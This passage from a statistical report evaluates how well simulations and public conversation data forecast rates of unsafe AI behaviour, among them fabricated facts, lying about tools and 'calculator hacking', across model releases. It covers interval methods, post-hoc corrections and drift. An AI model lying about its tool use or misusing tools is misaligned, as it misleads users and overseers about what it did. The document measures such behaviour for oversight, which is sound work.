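| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +570 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +76 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | +1 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −14 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −60 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −974 |

Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking dominate the mean. For a given ratio between forecast and outcome, the penalty is proportional to the rate, so errors in rare categories barely affect the score. The simulation underestimated extremism by a factor of 3.5, but that category counts about a seventieth as much as fabricated facts. The test therefore gives an auditor concerned with rare, severe harms little evidence for or against the forecasts.

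Williams and colleagues also report results by the size of the change. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the measured rate had moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first figure favours the simulation because it covers only categories where assuming no change was badly wrong, and a forecaster does not know beforehand which categories those are.

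The evidence on the direction of change is stronger. For changes of that size in disallowed content across three releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had previously provoked failures, predicted it correctly in 7. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where neither model in the comparison gave any unsafe answers, so the predicted change was zero.

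### Corrections after the outcomes were known

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. While analysing those outcomes, they found two errors in the figures used for comparison. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

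| Stage | Categories won against no change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

One error was a typo in the registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, which was entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Recomputing that category's score shows that the typo accounts for almost all of the shift between the last two rows, including the change of sign in the mean difference.

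The other error affected the comparison with the test prompts. Correcting it raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections worked against their own method, so deliberate selection is unlikely. Still, the correction shows that a mean over 20 categories is sensitive to a single entry.

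### Half an event and the zero forecast

A forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty as soon as one event occurred. The researchers prevented this by adding half an event to each count. This smoothing makes little difference to common categories, but it raises a forecast based on 3 events by 17% and one based on a single event by 50%. It can also create an apparent error where the counts agree. For example, if a simulation of 200,000 turns and 700,000 turns of later traffic both contain no events, the smoothed rates are 0.25 and 0.07 per 100,000, which differ by a factor of 3.5. For the rarest categories, an auditor should compare the counts and sample sizes instead of the ratio of smoothed rates.

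### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the web browser as a calculator. The simulation forecast 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

Sampling error cannot explain the difference between rates of 1.7 and 35.2 per 100,000 turns. The study does not publish the count behind the forecast, but 3 events in about 200,000 simulated turns would give a smoothed rate of 1.7. For that count, the exact interval is 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the prediction interval for 700,000 later turns is 1 to 33 events. A rate of 35.2 implies about 246. The conclusion would hold even if the forecast came from no events, because a smoothed rate of 1.7 would then imply a sample of about 29,000 turns and an exact upper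 limit of only 12.5 per 100,000.

To locate the error, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. Any gap between those simulated replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the simulation, apart from sampling error, because the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own conversations with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's then isolates the effect of different traffic. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

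forecast/measured = (simulated on old traffic/simulated on new traffic) × (simulated on new traffic/measured)

With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. This is plausible because calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, though they do not show which difference in the pipeline suppressed the behaviour.

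The repaired simulation appears to be more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic gave rates that were off by a median factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in rare categories. It compares these errors with a funnel, the range that would contain about 90% of them if the simulated and real rates were identical, and finds them mostly consistent with noise. This test is weak in rare categories because the funnel is wide. With 3 expected events in each sample, it extends to roughly a factor of 4, so a simulation that produced half the real rate would usually pass.

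OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model. If the simulations underestimate a behaviour's rate by the same factor for both models, the bias cancels in the ratio of the two rates. The comparison therefore helps estimate the direction and size of a change, but not the absolute rate.

Changes to the measurement pipeline also invalidate comparisons over time. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The July card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in that category, so most of the apparent sixfold drop probably comes from changes in measurement. For the same reason, OpenAI could not fairly check the April forecasts against GPT-5.5's real traffic. An auditor who changes the grader or the sampling procedure should run the old and new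 versions on the same sample before comparing months.

### Variation from week to week

Rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment, excluding GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, but among the most variable categories, the changes between models were larger. The researchers caution that updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and other adjustments during a deployment may explain some of the weekly variation.

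Small weekly samples probably also explain some of the week-to-week variation. If the weekly rates for GPT-5.2 come from the study's 200,000 conversations over about seven weeks, each week has around 27,000 turns. At the self-harm rate of 5 per 100,000, the expected count is 1.4 events a week, and counts from 0 to 4 would be ordinary. Even for harassment, with 15 expected events, the weekly count could range from 8 to 23 with no change in the true rate. Comparing the medians therefore overstates how much true rates drift within a deployment relative to how much they change between models.

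An auditor can separate the two by subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce. For equally large monthly samples with mean count k̄ and variance s², the relative variance of the true rate is approximately

(s² − k̄)/k̄²

Suppose six monthly samples of 200,000 turns contain 3, 1, 6, 2, 9 and 3 harmful turns. The mean is 4 and the variance is 8.8, which suggests that the true rate varied by about 55% around its average. But a constant rate would produce at least this much spread in about 5% of such series, so six months of counts this small are only weak evidence that the rate changed.

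### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors usually have no access to recent logs. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether the older public conversations in WildChat could replace those logs. They found that 95% of the predictions based on WildChat fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate in either direction (1.04 orders of magnitude). The correlation was 0.65.

If a WildChat simulation gives 3 events in 100,000 turns, the exact interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by 11 gives a range of 0.27 to 33 per 100,000. The exact interval correctly describes the new model's rate on WildChat conversations, but those differ from current traffic. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting.

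The match was worst for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks. In the six categories Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to these, the raw multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. But WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, so old conversations can still expose a new failure. An auditor could reasonably use them to rank categories or find failures, but not to certify that a rate is below a limit.

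The same problem can arise with recent data from the wrong setting. GPT-6 Astra received serious flags less often than its predecessor on coding tasks inside OpenAI, but OpenAI treats this as evidence only about internal use because outside traffic differs.

### When change matters more than the formula

A rough allowance for change can use the logarithm of the ratio between the later and earlier observed rates. If the two samples have k₁ and k₂ events and σ is the standard deviation of the true change on the log scale, a 95% range for the later rate is the earlier estimate multiplied or divided by

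exp(1.96 · √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + σ²))

Past changes give an estimate of σ. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the median change over the 20 categories was a factor of about 1.5. If changes follow a normal distribution on the log scale, σ is ln 1.5/0.674, or about 0.6. This estimate is slightly too large because the observed changes include sampling error.

The next table compares this allowance with the effect of choosing between the exact, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals. The columns for the limits show the highest of the three divided by the lowest. The last two columns are calculated for samples of equal size with the same count.

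| Count | Formulas disagree on lower limit by | Formulas disagree on upper limit by | Factor for sampling error | Factor with change added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.10 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

If the rate typically changes by a factor of 1.5 between models or months, that change moves the upper limit more than the choice among these three formulas does at any count of 1 or more, and the lower limit more at any count of 4 or more. The change is also larger than the sampling error once each sample has more than about 6 events. In a more stable system, where the rate typically changes by a factor of 1.2, the change exceeds the sampling error only above about 27 events. It still matters more than the choice of formula from 2 events upwards for the upper limit and from 8 upwards for the lower.

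Reading more turns soon stops improving the forecast much. Going from 30 to 100 events lowers the sampling factor from 1.7 to 1.3, but the combined factor only falls from 3.6 to 3.3. Beyond about 30 events, an auditor who wants to predict next month's rate gains more from sampling several separate weeks than from taking a larger sample of one week, because separate weeks show how much the rate moves.

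Even the combined factor does not guarantee 95% coverage. Under the normal model with σ = 0.6, an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would be five standard deviations from the mean and should almost never happen, but it happened in one of 20 categories. The auditor therefore needs a fresh sample after a change of model, tools or measurement before making any claim about the new rate.
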